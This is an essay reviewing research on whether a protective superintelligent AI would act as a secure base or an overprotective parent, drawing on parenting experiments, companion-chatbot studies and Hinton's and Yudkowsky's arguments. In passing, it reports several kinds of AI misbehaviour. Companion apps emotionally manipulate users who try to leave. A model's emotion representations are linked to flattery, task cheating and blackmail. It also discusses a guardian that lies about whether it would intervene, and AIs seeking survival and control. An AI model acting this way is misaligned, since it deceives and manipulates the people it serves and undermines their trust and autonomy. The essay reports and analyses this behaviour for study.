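After their mothers had been controlling, the children expected to do worse and said they were more scared. Raters who watched the talks saw no clear increase in anxiety overall, but they did see more in children whose mothers had described them beforehand as anxious or shy. The less anxious children were, if anything, slightly calmer after being controlled. The paper's abstract suggests that the effects on children's expectations and feelings also depended on temperament, but its results show no reliable sign of that.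 The finding that observed anxiety depended on temperament is fragile, since it comes from about 18 children and only just reached statistical significance.

After the talk, the difference in confidence was gone. The children judged their own performance almost identically however their mothers had behaved. Thirlwall and Creswell suggest that giving the talk successfully restored the confidence that the preparation had taken away. If so, a protector who hovers beforehand but lets people act for themselves may do fairly little lasting harm, while one who acts for them also takes away the experience that would have restored their confidence.

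*Intergenerational Transmission of Anxious Information Processing Biases* describes a study by Becker and Ginsburg that makes this less certain. The researchers watched mothers help children aged 6 to 14 prepare a speech. Children with more controlling mothers reported more distress and did judge their performance more harshly afterwards. Nobody had told these mothers how to behave, though, so they may have been more controlling because their children were already struggling.

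### Fathers, and a puzzle with the opposite result

Burniston (2025), in *Why Children Develop Anxiety Problems*, repeated the design with 25 fathers and their young children, excluding fathers who were anxious themselves. The children wore heart sensors because four-year-olds aren't always good at reporting how they feel. The table compares the average ratings from this experiment with those from the experiment with mothers, all on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher numbers mean more scared in the first two rows and a worse performance compared with other children in the last two.

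| | Mother restrained | Mother controlling | Father restrained | Father controlling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scared, before preparing | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| Scared, after preparing | 1.80 | 2.57 | 1.29 | 1.92 |
| How I will do | 1.45 | 2.43 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| How I did | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.38 | 1.62 |

The best reason to believe the extra fear is real is that it also appeared with fathers, where there was no gap between the groups of children at the start. In the experiment with mothers, part of the gap existed before the preparation started, so the controlling behaviour probably added less fear than the second row suggests.

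None of these children were terrified. Even those with controlling mothers expected, on average, to do a little better than other children.

The drop in confidence, the strongest result with mothers, didn't appear with fathers. Burniston tentatively suggests that control by fathers and by mothers may work differently, but with about two dozen children in each experiment, the difference could also be due to chance. Temperament made no difference to any of the results.

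The heart data didn't clearly support the children's reports. The sensors measured how much the time between heartbeats varied, and this variation falls under stress. It fell during both talks, by about 31 milliseconds after control and 23 after restraint, but the sample was too small to tell whether the two drops really differed.

An older experiment found nearly the opposite. Greening (2011), in *The impact of an Experimental Manipulation of Maternal Involvement on Children’s Anxiety*, gave 38 children aged 8 to 11 difficult puzzles to do with their mothers, who were highly involved in one condition and much less involved in the other. With highly involved mothers, the children avoided the task less and tended to report less anxiety, but they also felt less in control.

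The puzzles were hard, so a mother who held back while her child was stuck may have seemed unhelpful rather than respectful. In the talks, the restrained parents still helped when asked, and any four-year-old can say something about a fun day out. Getting a lot of help may also be pleasant while it lasts. Greening measured how children felt about a task their mothers were helping with, whereas de Wilde and Rapee measured anxiety over a speech that the child had to prepare alone. A girl could enjoy a puzzle because her mother is doing half of it, but dread having to do the next one alone. Her lower sense of control would be an early sign of that dread, though in Greening's data it wasn't related to anxiety or avoidance.

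### Minutes and years

All these experiments are short, and each uses only one or two tasks. The samples are also narrow. For example, the main earner had a higher professional job in nearly nine in ten of the families that Thirlwall and Creswell visited. The effects are also much milder than an anxiety disorder, since ten minutes of control left children only slightly more scared of a talk.

The small effects could add up. A child whose father finishes everything for her might come to expect it, practise less, fall behind her friends and then really need the help. The effects could also fade, as the lost confidence seems to have done after a single talk. We can't tell which from the experiments. Longitudinal studies could show it, but their results are mixed. In her thesis *Parenting Behaviours and Child Anxiety*, Scowen (2025) analysed data on older adolescents and found no evidence that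 perceived overcontrol and social anxiety increased each other over time.

Scowen also reviewed 20 experiments in which researchers changed how parents behaved and then measured children's anxiety. The clearest effects came from parents signalling danger rather than from control. Children became more anxious when their parents acted afraid or told them that something was dangerous, and when they checked a parent's face to judge whether something was safe and saw alarm. In some experiments, the effects of fearful behaviour and warnings outlasted the session. A guardian that announced every plot and pandemic it had prevented might well make people more anxious, even if it never interfered with what they did.

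## Whether a machine can be a secure base: studies of AI assistants, companions and robots

Research on protection has covered human parents, spouses and strangers, whereas a guardian would be a machine. Nobody has studied a machine that protects people as a guardian would, but researchers have studied chatbots, companion apps and robots. Some examine whether people treat a machine as an attachment figure, and others examine whether a machine's help strengthens or weakens people's own abilities. The two questions can have different answers, since a woman may feel nothing for the assistant that writes her reports and still get worse at writing them herself.

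### What would count as a secure base

People readily talk about bonds with machines and give their robot vacuum cleaners names and genders, so warm words about a machine are weak evidence of attachment. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) describes what better evidence would look like, starting from Ainsworth's account of an affectional bond. Such a bond lasts, matters emotionally, and is with a particular individual whom no other can replace. The person wants to stay close to that individual and is distressed when something forces them apart. The bond is an attachment only if the person also looks to the other for comfort and security and uses them as a base for exploring.

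On their account, a study that claims to have found a secure base has to show three things:

- The bond is selective. The person prefers this machine to a matched alternative, ideally an identical one that has no history with them.
- The person is somewhere new or uncertain, where exploring has a cost.
- The researchers control whether the machine is available, and the person explores more when it is than when it isn't.

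Khan and Blagrove sketch an experiment to test whether a robot can be a secure base. After getting to know a robot, a person works on a hard, perhaps insoluble, puzzle over several sessions. In one session the robot is away, in another it is present but silent, and in a third it encourages the person without helping. In a fourth, a matched but unfamiliar robot sits silently. If the familiar robot is a secure base, the person should keep trying longer when it is present than when it is away, and the unfamiliar robot should make no difference.

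The test for a safe haven is different, because the person has to go to the machine when frightened or upset. Calming the person down isn't enough, since other things, such as a warm bath, can do that too.

The selectivity requirement is hard to apply to a guardian, because there would presumably be only one, and nobody could offer people an identical alternative. But it does distinguish feeling safe because of an attachment from feeling safe because help is available. A hiker may go further because she can phone mountain rescue, without being attached to anyone in the team. If a guardian made people bolder in that way, attachment research would be a less direct guide to their behaviour than it seems.

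Khan and Blagrove see no theoretical reason why a relationship with a machine couldn't meet the criteria for attachment. They say that relationships with pets have met them, and they cite an argument by Granqvist and colleagues that believers' relationships with God do too, although God has no physical presence. The example of God is relevant here because a guardian might be almost as hard to see.

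Khan and Blagrove applied their procedure to a sample of published studies, though, and found that none had established an attachment. Several claimed a bond without establishing any lasting relationship. In one, 16 people listened to a robot give two speeches of under three minutes each and then rated the statement "I felt a bond with the Robot while it was speaking". The sample wasn't exhaustive, so a better study may exist.

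### Comfort from chatbots and robots

Some people say they turn to AI much as they would to a person. In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) ran a pilot survey of 56 young Chinese adults who had used AI. It had two questions each on wanting closeness, seeking a safe haven and having a secure base. The researchers counted AI as serving a function if the person chose it in answer to either question. By this generous standard, 52 per cent sought closeness to AI.

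The questionnaire can't show that AI is a secure base in the sense that matters for a guardian, which is making people more willing to explore. Yang and Oshio's example of a secure-base question is whom you would want to tell first if you achieved something good. Someone who answers "ChatGPT" may be proud, lonely or up late, but her answer doesn't show that ChatGPT made her more willing to try. The main study, which had 265 participants according to Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*, tested a scale of how anxious or avoidant people are with AI. The scale is useful for comparing users, but it measures feelings about AI rather than exploration.

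AI companions are chatbots, such as Replika, that companies build for lasting emotional relationships. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that users' relationships with them are attachments, because users stay close to the companion, suffer when they lose it, go to it for comfort and use it as a secure base.

His case is strongest when it comes to comfort. In experiments he ran with colleagues, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief recurred through a week of daily use but didn't build up. Another team found that texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the human pairs had briefly met in person beforehand.

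These experiments show that a companion can comfort people, but they don't quite show that it is a safe haven, because the researchers told people to talk to it. Surveys offer some evidence that people seek this comfort on their own. In 2025, 12 per cent of 1,060 American teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven students for *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*. The students liked ChatGPT because it wouldn't judge them, but one student admitted that they might "use the AI as a crutch" to avoid being vulnerable with another person.

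Of the robot studies that Khan and Blagrove examined, one by Nozawa and colleagues came closest to showing a robot acting as a safe haven. Families had a robot at home for seven days, and the researchers staged a separation and reunion much like the Strange Situation. The children touched the robot more during the separation, so they seem to have sought it out under stress. But the researchers only compared children who had a robot with children who didn't, and never offered a child a second, unfamiliar robot, so another object, such as a teddy bear, might have worked as well.

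### Whether the bond is with one machine

Some users grieve for their AI companions. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature in 2023, users' Reddit posts became sadder, and more of them expressed longing for the old companion. De Freitas reports that Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology he asked about, though less than a pet. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked it below all their human relationships.

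*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied posts in five Reddit communities about losing an AI companion. The paper opens with a married man who had role-played as a prince with a female knight "who was always protecting me". In the role-play he pranked her and ran around, and he described feeling a peace, comfort and freedom that he didn't always feel in real life. Then he noticed how much time he was spending in that world, uninstalled the app, and felt empty.

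Few accounts of AI describe a protector this explicitly, and this one reads a little like a description of a child playing near a parent. But all his exploring took place inside the game. An attachment figure isn't much of a secure base if its protection makes someone bolder only in an imaginary kingdom while he spends less time on the real world. This is also one Reddit user's account, and people who write about losing a companion are probably more attached than most.

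A user who grieves for a lost service might still be content with any equivalent, so grief alone doesn't show that a bond is selective. The best evidence of selectivity comes from owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO. After Sony stopped supporting the older models in 2014, some owners paid other firms to keep their own dogs running, although they could have bought working replacements. Some bomb-disposal operators have likewise turned down an identical robot and asked for their own to be repaired.

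By contrast, the results of one study suggest that AI companions may be easier to replace than their users believe. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users chat with a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, the users' views of it had begun to converge with their views of their own companions. Still, a person can rate two chatbots alike and refuse to swap one for the other.

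Khan and Blagrove point out that when a company retires a companion, every user loses it abruptly and at the same moment. Human bereavement is rarely like that. If people did become attached to a guardian and it failed, they would all lose it together, and anyone who might comfort them would have lost it too.

### From comfort to exploration

*What robots can teach us about intimacy* (Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2016) came closer to the right kind of experiment than most later research has. Students in Israel sat one at a time opposite Travis, a faceless robot 28 centimetres tall. In the first study, 102 students told Travis about something that was worrying them. For some, chosen at random, Travis nodded, swayed and displayed lines such as "You must have gone through a very difficult time". For the others, it only asked them to continue. The students thought they were testing a speech-recognition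 program, but an operator in another room was choosing the gestures and text.

Students who had talked to the responsive Travis had a stronger wish to have it with them in stressful situations, such as dental treatment, which is a wish for a safe haven. In a second study, people told a robot about something good that had happened to them and later did a stressful task. Those whose robot had been responsive saw themselves more favourably during the task, which the researchers treated as a secure-base effect.

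The experiment assigned people at random and put them in a stressful setting. But they had only just met the robot, so they can't have had a lasting bond with it. Feeling better about oneself is also only a step towards exploring. And because the comparison was with an unresponsive robot, we can't tell whether the responsive one raised people's confidence or the unresponsive one lowered it. In Sorce and Emde's playroom study, by contrast, the toddlers knew their mothers well and the researchers measured how much the toddlers explored.

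De Freitas concedes that the evidence is most tentative for the secure-base part of his argument. He reasons that if companions are secure bases, their benefits should extend to the rest of people's lives. In one six-week study, students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who received nothing. Among the surveyed teenagers, 18 per cent used companions to practise social interactions. Both findings are encouraging, but the students might have gained as much from a weekly phone call, and the teenagers' answers don't show whether they went on to approach anyone.

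The table applies Khan and Blagrove's test to the main pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Bond with one particular machine | New or stressful setting | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Oshio's pilot survey | Not tested | No | Nothing | Whom people say they turn to |
| De Freitas's loneliness experiments | Not tested | No | Companion or another activity | Loneliness |
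| Nozawa's home robot | Not tested | Yes, a separation | Which families had a robot | Contact with the robot, heart activity |
| Birnbaum's second study | No, they had just met | Yes, a stressful task | Whether the robot was responsive | How people saw themselves |

Machines can clearly comfort people, and some evidence suggests that people seek out that comfort when distressed. This is early support for the idea that a machine can be a safe haven. These studies don't show whether a machine can be a secure base, because none of them measured whether people explored more when a familiar machine was available.

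Constant availability may have made the case for AI as a secure base look stronger than it is. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) cites the idea that an AI that is always there and never judges shows "super-secure base behavior". But Feeney and Thrush's research on couples found that non-interference and encouragement matter as well as availability, and a chatbot can be always available yet encourage only more chatting. When Kaffee and colleagues sent 368 emotionally loaded messages to four AI models from 2025, all four produced replies that deepened the companionship much more often than replies that set limits, for example by pointing the user towards other people.

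Some companion apps go further and make it hard to leave. De Freitas describes an audit of five major platforms, all of which had chatbots that emotionally manipulated users who tried to say goodbye. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics kept people talking longer, and De Freitas thinks they work by making users feel responsible for the companion. Bowlby saw something similar in anxious mothers whose children ended up looking after them. But these companies make money from engagement, whereas a guardian would have no obvious reason to want people to keep it company.

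### What people can do once the AI is gone

Researchers know more about whether help from a machine weakens people's own efforts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. Some participants, chosen at random, worked on a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem and were not penalized for wrong answers.

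The first two experiments used fractions and the third used reading comprehension. The figures below are for the last three problems, when nobody had any help.

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
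| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had just had access to the AI solved fewer problems without it than people who had never had it. The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The rule excluded 3 per cent of the AI group and 26 per cent of the others, so the AI group kept more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test everyone took beforehand. The gap was then 6 points, which is the better estimate for fractions.

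The evidence on persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the second and largest experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference in reading comprehension was statistically significant, but the researchers counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, because nobody could have read the passage that quickly. All three differences point the same way, so I would guess there is a real effect on persistence, probably a small one.

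Skipping also explains at most about half of the gap in problems solved. Practice could explain much of the rest, because by the time of the test the people without AI had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems themselves, while many of the others had copied the answers. This could produce a gap even if the AI damaged no one's ability. Answering five reading questions probably didn't teach adults much about reading, so motivation may matter more there.

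Children who gave up sooner after an adult took over their puzzle may simply have expected more help. Liu's participants could no longer ask for help, so if they did persist less, expecting it can't be the whole reason, at least for adults in the first few minutes.

Liu and colleagues suggest two other reasons. After seeing an AI finish a task in seconds, people may find the same task unreasonably slow to do by hand. And people who never struggle on their own may not find out what they are capable of. Participants may also simply have been annoyed at losing the AI. In the second and third experiments, the people without AI also lost a sidebar, but it had contained only solutions they had already seen or general advice on taking tests, so they had little to miss.

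These results are awkward for the hopeful view of a guardian because the AI never interfered. It stayed in its sidebar and helped only when someone asked. By Ainsworth's standards it was available and restrained, like the parent on the bench, yet people still did worse without it afterwards. The closest parallel in the research on families is accommodation, as when the father lay beside his frightened daughter because she wanted him to.

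### Answers and hints

The kind of help people ask for may matter. At the end of the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and 27 per cent said they had asked for hints or explanations. Those who had asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as people who never had the AI.

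Liu and colleagues didn't assign people to ask for answers or hints, so the difference may come from the people rather than from how they used the AI. The remaining 12 per cent of the group, who said they hadn't used the AI at all, solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent in the group that never had it. Because they hadn't used the AI, it can't explain their higher score. They were probably keener or more able to begin with, although all the groups had done about equally well on three easy opening problems. People who ask for hints may also be keener than people who ask for answers.

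Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem through random assignment. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, they gave some high-school students GPT-4 to use while practising mathematics, and gave others a version set up as a tutor that offered hints. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the students with ordinary GPT-4 later did worse without it, and the tutor version partly prevented this harm. Because the students didn't choose their version, the study is better evidence that the form of help matters than the comparison within Liu's experiment.

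It also fits the research on autonomy support, since a tutor that gives a hint leaves the student something to solve. But even an AI designed to protect learning removed only part of the harm. Hints also suited these students because they had come to learn mathematics, whereas someone who wants a guardian to stop an epidemic wants the guardian to solve the problem.

We don't know how long such effects last. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes. They cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed a more lasting loss, but that finding concerns how much they remembered, not how hard they tried.

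### Reliance outside the laboratory

Outside experiments, people may rely on AI more than they notice. Lin and Hou cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who compared what users said about their use of AI with logs of their conversations. Only 11.8 per cent said they used it for companionship, but 92.9 per cent showed companionship-style behaviour in the logs. The size of this gap depends on how broadly the researchers defined such behaviour, but it suggests that people might answer inaccurately if a survey asked whether they depend on a guardian.

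Khan and Blagrove raise a related worry about the body. If someone's stress responses or sleep come to rely on a particular machine, the person may truthfully report enjoying it and discover the reliance only when the machine stops. This prediction comes from research on animals and human couples, and nobody has shown the effect with a machine.

Professionals could also lose skills at work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported signs of this among doctors who had become used to AI during colonoscopies. Their study was observational, so some other change at the hospitals over the same period might explain the result. But it concerns people who were already competent, whereas most research on overparenting concerns people still growing up.

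Handing a task to a machine isn't always a loss. Hardly anyone regrets being worse at long division than Victorian clerks were. Liu and colleagues reply that people need fractions and reading to learn harder things, which is a fair point about schoolchildren. For an adult under a guardian, the loss would depend on whether she gave up a chore or a skill that other abilities build on, such as judging whether a risk is worth taking.

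### A helper that stays

Liu's experiments measure what happens after people lose the AI's help, whereas a guardian would normally stay. While they had the AI, people solved more problems and skipped fewer than those working alone. This doesn't show that the AI made them more persistent, because the solved problems included copied answers.

For life under a guardian that never left, it would be more useful to measure what people choose to attempt while it is there. A person with a reliable assistant might take on a project she would never have started alone, and learn a great deal from it. The experiments by Liu and colleagues couldn't have detected that benefit, because the researchers set the problems and participants couldn't use the AI's help to try something harder.

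The other gap is that an assistant that answers questions isn't a protector. Some companions may have kept people from harm. In a study that De Freitas cites, 3 per cent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from committing suicide, but that figure doesn't show whether feeling protected made anyone bolder. Unlike answering a question, which replaces some of a person's effort, preventing a disaster may replace none of it and may leave her free to put more effort elsewhere.

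Researchers could study this difference with today's systems. They might give one group of programmers an AI that stays silent unless a programmer is about to do something irreversible, such as deleting a customer database. A second group would get an AI that writes code when asked, and a third would get neither. If protection works as a secure base, the first group should try more ambitious changes than the third while the AI is on, and do no worse than the third once it is switched off. Nobody in the research described here has tried this, so there is much more evidence about the harm of having machines do things for people than about the effects of having machines keep them safe.

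## Arguments about how a superintelligent guardian would behave

Research on parents and chatbots offers some evidence of how different kinds of protection might affect people, but we have only arguments about which kind a superintelligent guardian would provide. Optimists mostly argue from the guardian's motives, saying that if it cared about people as a good parent does, it would know when to hold back. Pessimists focus on its power, and some of their worries apply even to a guardian with excellent motives.

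### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton's proposal is mainly about why something much cleverer than people would let them live. He expects any smart AI to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He doubts that people could dominate such a system, so he wants developers to make it care about people. Rogelberg reported in 2025 that Hinton thinks the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby. A superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own code, but Hinton added that most AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die.

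In 2026, Hinton told a Toronto conference that only caring AIs would protect people from rogue ones, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. That role would make them guardians. He also prefers mothers to assistants as a model for AI because "you can't fire your mother". Boran (2026) quotes this remark with some scorn in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*.

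A parent can love a child and still overprotect her, but Hinton has said little about that. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) both report his comments on care and survival. He came closest to discussing autonomy on a slide in Toronto, which read that AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". People can't realise their potential without trying things, so a guardian with this aim would have some reason to let them try. But someone has to judge how limited that potential is, and a guardian that underestimated people might take over from them, much as the adult in the takeover experiment did with the four-year-olds' puzzles.

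Hinton compares people living with a superintelligent AI to a baby with her mother, but a baby needs less independence than an older child. A baby controls her mother by crying, which brings the mother to her. In attachment research terms, this shows that the mother is available, but not whether she interferes. People might want to be able to send a guardian away as well as summon it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

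### A parent that steps back

*What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, fills in some of what Hinton leaves out. It considers several models for a superintelligence, including an oracle and a genie. It warns that both might comply too readily with malicious or ill-informed requests, and prefers a parent who treats the child's autonomy as a goal. Such a parent creates a protected setting where the child can make small mistakes without catastrophe, and gradually removes support as the child becomes more competent.

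Supporters of the secure-base view would argue, roughly, that a guardian that cared about people would want them to do well in the long run. It could read everything psychologists have written about autonomy support and overparenting, and would presumably understand it better than they do. It need not share the anxiety that may make some parents overprotective. By preventing real catastrophes, it could also make ordinary risks safer to take. Supporters would therefore expect it to step back so that people could learn to do things themselves, as a father does when he lets go of his daughter's bicycle.

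The author describes the post as "riffing and curious", and it is mostly about how a superintelligence should behave. The author suggests that the choice of analogy could also affect how an AI actually behaves, because such analogies may end up in system prompts, the standing instructions developers give a model. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, makes the related suggestion that people trying to align AI with human values should look to those who raise children, including grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers.

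Some of the post's parenting advice is hard to apply. It recommends giving children room to fail "as long as they don't hurt themselves or get discouraged". Taken strictly, that condition rules out climbing trees, because children can fall, and probably most first attempts at the violin, because beginners often get discouraged. The advice to remove support as competence grows also assumes that humanity can grow up in the relevant sense, which is a separate question.

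### Whether a machine could care

The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks the comparison with a mother fails. As Boran summarises his objection, maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. A machine could at best simulate caring, which wouldn't guarantee how the machine would behave once its incentives changed.

A guardian may not need the biology that drives parents to care for their young. An opinion piece on illuminem describes how oestrogen and progesterone prepare the body for birth, and how hormonal and neural systems turn adults who avoid infants into adults who find caring for them irresistible. But a lifeguard can be good at the job without feeling anything in particular for the swimmers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, replying to Hinton, proposed building in "submission to humans" and empathy as fixed objectives, along with simple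 rules such as not running people over. His approach wouldn't require hormones, but nobody knows how to write an objective that reliably captures empathy.

Another reply is that human care depends less on instinct than the phrase "maternal instinct" suggests. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* points out that many women don't connect with their babies immediately and that the bond often develops over time. Adoptive parents bond with their children without going through the pregnancy. So experience can produce much of the bond, although in every known case the parent has had a mammal's brain.

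Hinton would probably reject Thagard's premise. In June 2026 he said that non-biological things can be "other beings like us" and that current AI models are already conscious (Big Technology, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*). Most researchers in his field disagree. Even if he is right, a conscious machine might not care about anyone.

Some evidence suggests that a machine can have states that work a little like emotions. According to *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (2026), a company's press release and so a weak source, researchers at Anthropic found representations of emotions inside one of its models that influenced the model's behavior. The examples were flattery, cheating on tasks and blackmail, rather than the maternal behavior Hinton had in mind.

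*Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, a later response to Thagard, may offer a better objection to maternal AI than his. It agrees that maternal AI is implausible but argues that the missing biochemistry is only part of the problem, because simulated emotion is strategic. A machine that shows concern only to achieve another goal may stop when concern no longer serves that goal. People would find it very hard to tell such a guardian from one that reliably put their welfare first. So Thagard and his allies have a good case for doubting that anyone could verify a guardian's motives, but a weaker one for thinking that no machine could have the right ones.

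For the choice between a secure base and an overprotective parent, however, the hormones settle very little. Helicopter parents have them too.

### Help that leaves nothing to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning about superintelligence, made the pessimistic case in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He assumes that the AI is trying to help and asks what happens when it is far more capable than the person it helps.

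A superintelligent helper might leave a person no slack, Yudkowsky's term for outcomes that still depend on what the person does. Human helpers always leave some, because they can't foresee or control most of someone else's life. Even rich parents who help too much leave their children plenty to do, although a trust fund of a hundred million dollars may leave the children little reason to do it.

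Yudkowsky distinguishes two dangers. A guardian's help could be so strong that good outcomes no longer depend on a person's own choices, or people could believe the help is so reliable that they stop trying. Researchers have some evidence on reliance, but nobody has studied the first danger, because no parent could provide help that strong.

The guardian might try to keep people from relying on it by pretending that it wouldn't step in. Yudkowsky notes that this didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who each chaired the US central bank. A superintelligence might lie more successfully, but he argues that people want to steer their own lives, and the lie would only make them believe they were.

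He illustrates the danger of overly strong help with an example about money. An AI predicts that a woman will make $999,750 by her own efforts, and it gives her $250 to ensure she has at least $1,000,000. On one view, she made 99.975 per cent of the money herself. On another, her work made no difference, because the AI would have given her the full million if it had predicted she would do nothing. An AI that simply gave her a million dollars and left would have interfered less, because everything she then earned would have added to her total.

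| The AI's policy | If she works | If she does nothing | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give whatever brings her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give $250 regardless | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Give $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The size of a gift therefore doesn't show how much it interferes. The woman also couldn't identify the AI's policy by watching it. If she works, she receives $250 under both of the first two policies, which differ only in what the AI would have done if she hadn't worked. A reader made much the same point in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. So people under a guardian would need to know its policy before they could know whether their efforts made a difference.

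The argument is much weaker against a guardian that guarantees only a low minimum. If the AI topped people up to $20,000 instead of a million, the woman's work would still be worth $979,750 to her. Protection from being killed or enslaved looks like such a minimum, since it leaves people to find their own jobs, friends and causes. Yudkowsky also accepts that sometimes only the result matters. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI cured it.

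### Responsibility for every setback

A guardian might find it difficult to keep the minimum low. Parents hold back partly because they can't see or prevent everything. A mother making lunch when her son falls off his bicycle two streets away didn't choose the fall, but a guardian that foresaw it and could have stopped it without giving anything up would have to choose to let it happen. It would face the same choice about every burnt hand, failed business and unwise marriage. Yudkowsky's AI is in this position as soon as it has forecast the woman's earnings, because even giving her nothing means deciding that $999,750 is enough.

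People would also know that the guardian was making these choices. Suppose a climber dies in an avalanche, and his sister knows that the guardian foresaw it. She has a grievance that nobody would have against a mountain rescue team that arrived too late. Others would join her in demanding that the guardian stop the next avalanche, and the guardian would find it hard to refuse, because stopping one avalanche takes almost nothing away from anybody. The same would be true of each later rescue, so a guardian that agreed every time could become overprotective even though each decision looked reasonable.

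Knowing about the guardian's choices might also change what people learn from failure. A girl who fails her driving test usually blames her parking or the examiner. If she knew that a superintelligence had let her fail, she might wonder whether it thought she wasn't ready or had chosen this failure as a lesson for her.

This argument from responsibility has limits. A superintelligence may be unable to foresee everything, and it wouldn't be choosing the setbacks it couldn't foresee. It could also decide not to look, like a father who could read his daughter's diary and doesn't, although people might blame it for that too. Allowing a preventable harm also isn't always wrong. Doctors let competent adults refuse life-saving treatment, and most people think doctors should. The guardian could give the same reason for not protecting a climber who understood the risk of an avalanche, but not for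 failing to protect a six-year-old, or a walker whom the same avalanche buried in the valley.

### Rules, requests and fading away

Yudkowsky's own answer is fixed rules instead of case-by-case help. He took the idea from courts, which follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and plan around it. If anything resembled a god, he writes, people would pray to it, but nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because people understand that gravity doesn't adjust to anyone's needs. A superintelligence could provide a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes, and not interfere beyond that.

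The guardian might, for instance, announce that it stops avalanches heading for villages but not those on high peaks. The climber and his sister would then know before he set out that it wouldn't protect him from avalanches there. The guardian would make no exceptions for people who pleaded, so rescues couldn't accumulate one at a time. If people had helped write the rule, they would share responsibility for what it allowed.

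A rule wouldn't entirely remove the guardian's responsibility, since the guardian could still have saved the climber and could change the rule tomorrow. The rules would also have to stay simple, and Yudkowsky thinks modern legal systems are already too complicated, since nobody can know all the regulations. One commenter doubted that good rules could be simple, because what people want from them is much more complicated than gravity. This commenter suspected that people might find a guardian easier to predict if it seemed like a person. According to another comment, people can predict judges because they can reason as judges do, but would find it harder to predict a being much smarter than themselves.

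Alternatively, the guardian could help only when someone asked. A climber who didn't call for help would have chosen to manage alone, which makes responsibility clearer. But people can't ask for protection from a pandemic or a rogue AI they haven't noticed, and those dangers are among the best reasons to want a guardian. They could agree to such protection in advance, as patients do when they sign instructions for their care in case they become unconscious. This would combine a fixed rule with consent.

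Helping only on request wouldn't stop people from relying on the guardian too much. People in Liu's experiments did worse after losing an AI that had helped only when asked. Requests can also conflict, as when a mother asks the guardian to keep her grown son off the mountain. Even help that seems harmless may harm a third person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how much influence a bystander loses when an AI works for someone else. A guardian receiving requests from billions of people would have to refuse many of them, and it would have to answer for each of those choices.

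A few weeks earlier, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky had imagined an even quieter guardian. It would set up a world that works by better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and disappear when people no longer needed it. Until then, people might think about it as rarely as most city-dwellers think about clean water.

A silent guardian would avoid nearly all interference, but it might also give up some of what a secure base provides. If adults need some sign of attention, as the toddlers in Sorce and Emde's playroom did, the guardian would still keep them safe but might not make them bolder. Its vanishing would also severely test whether people could cope alone, because if it had dealt with every rogue AI for a century, nobody else would have any practice at doing so.

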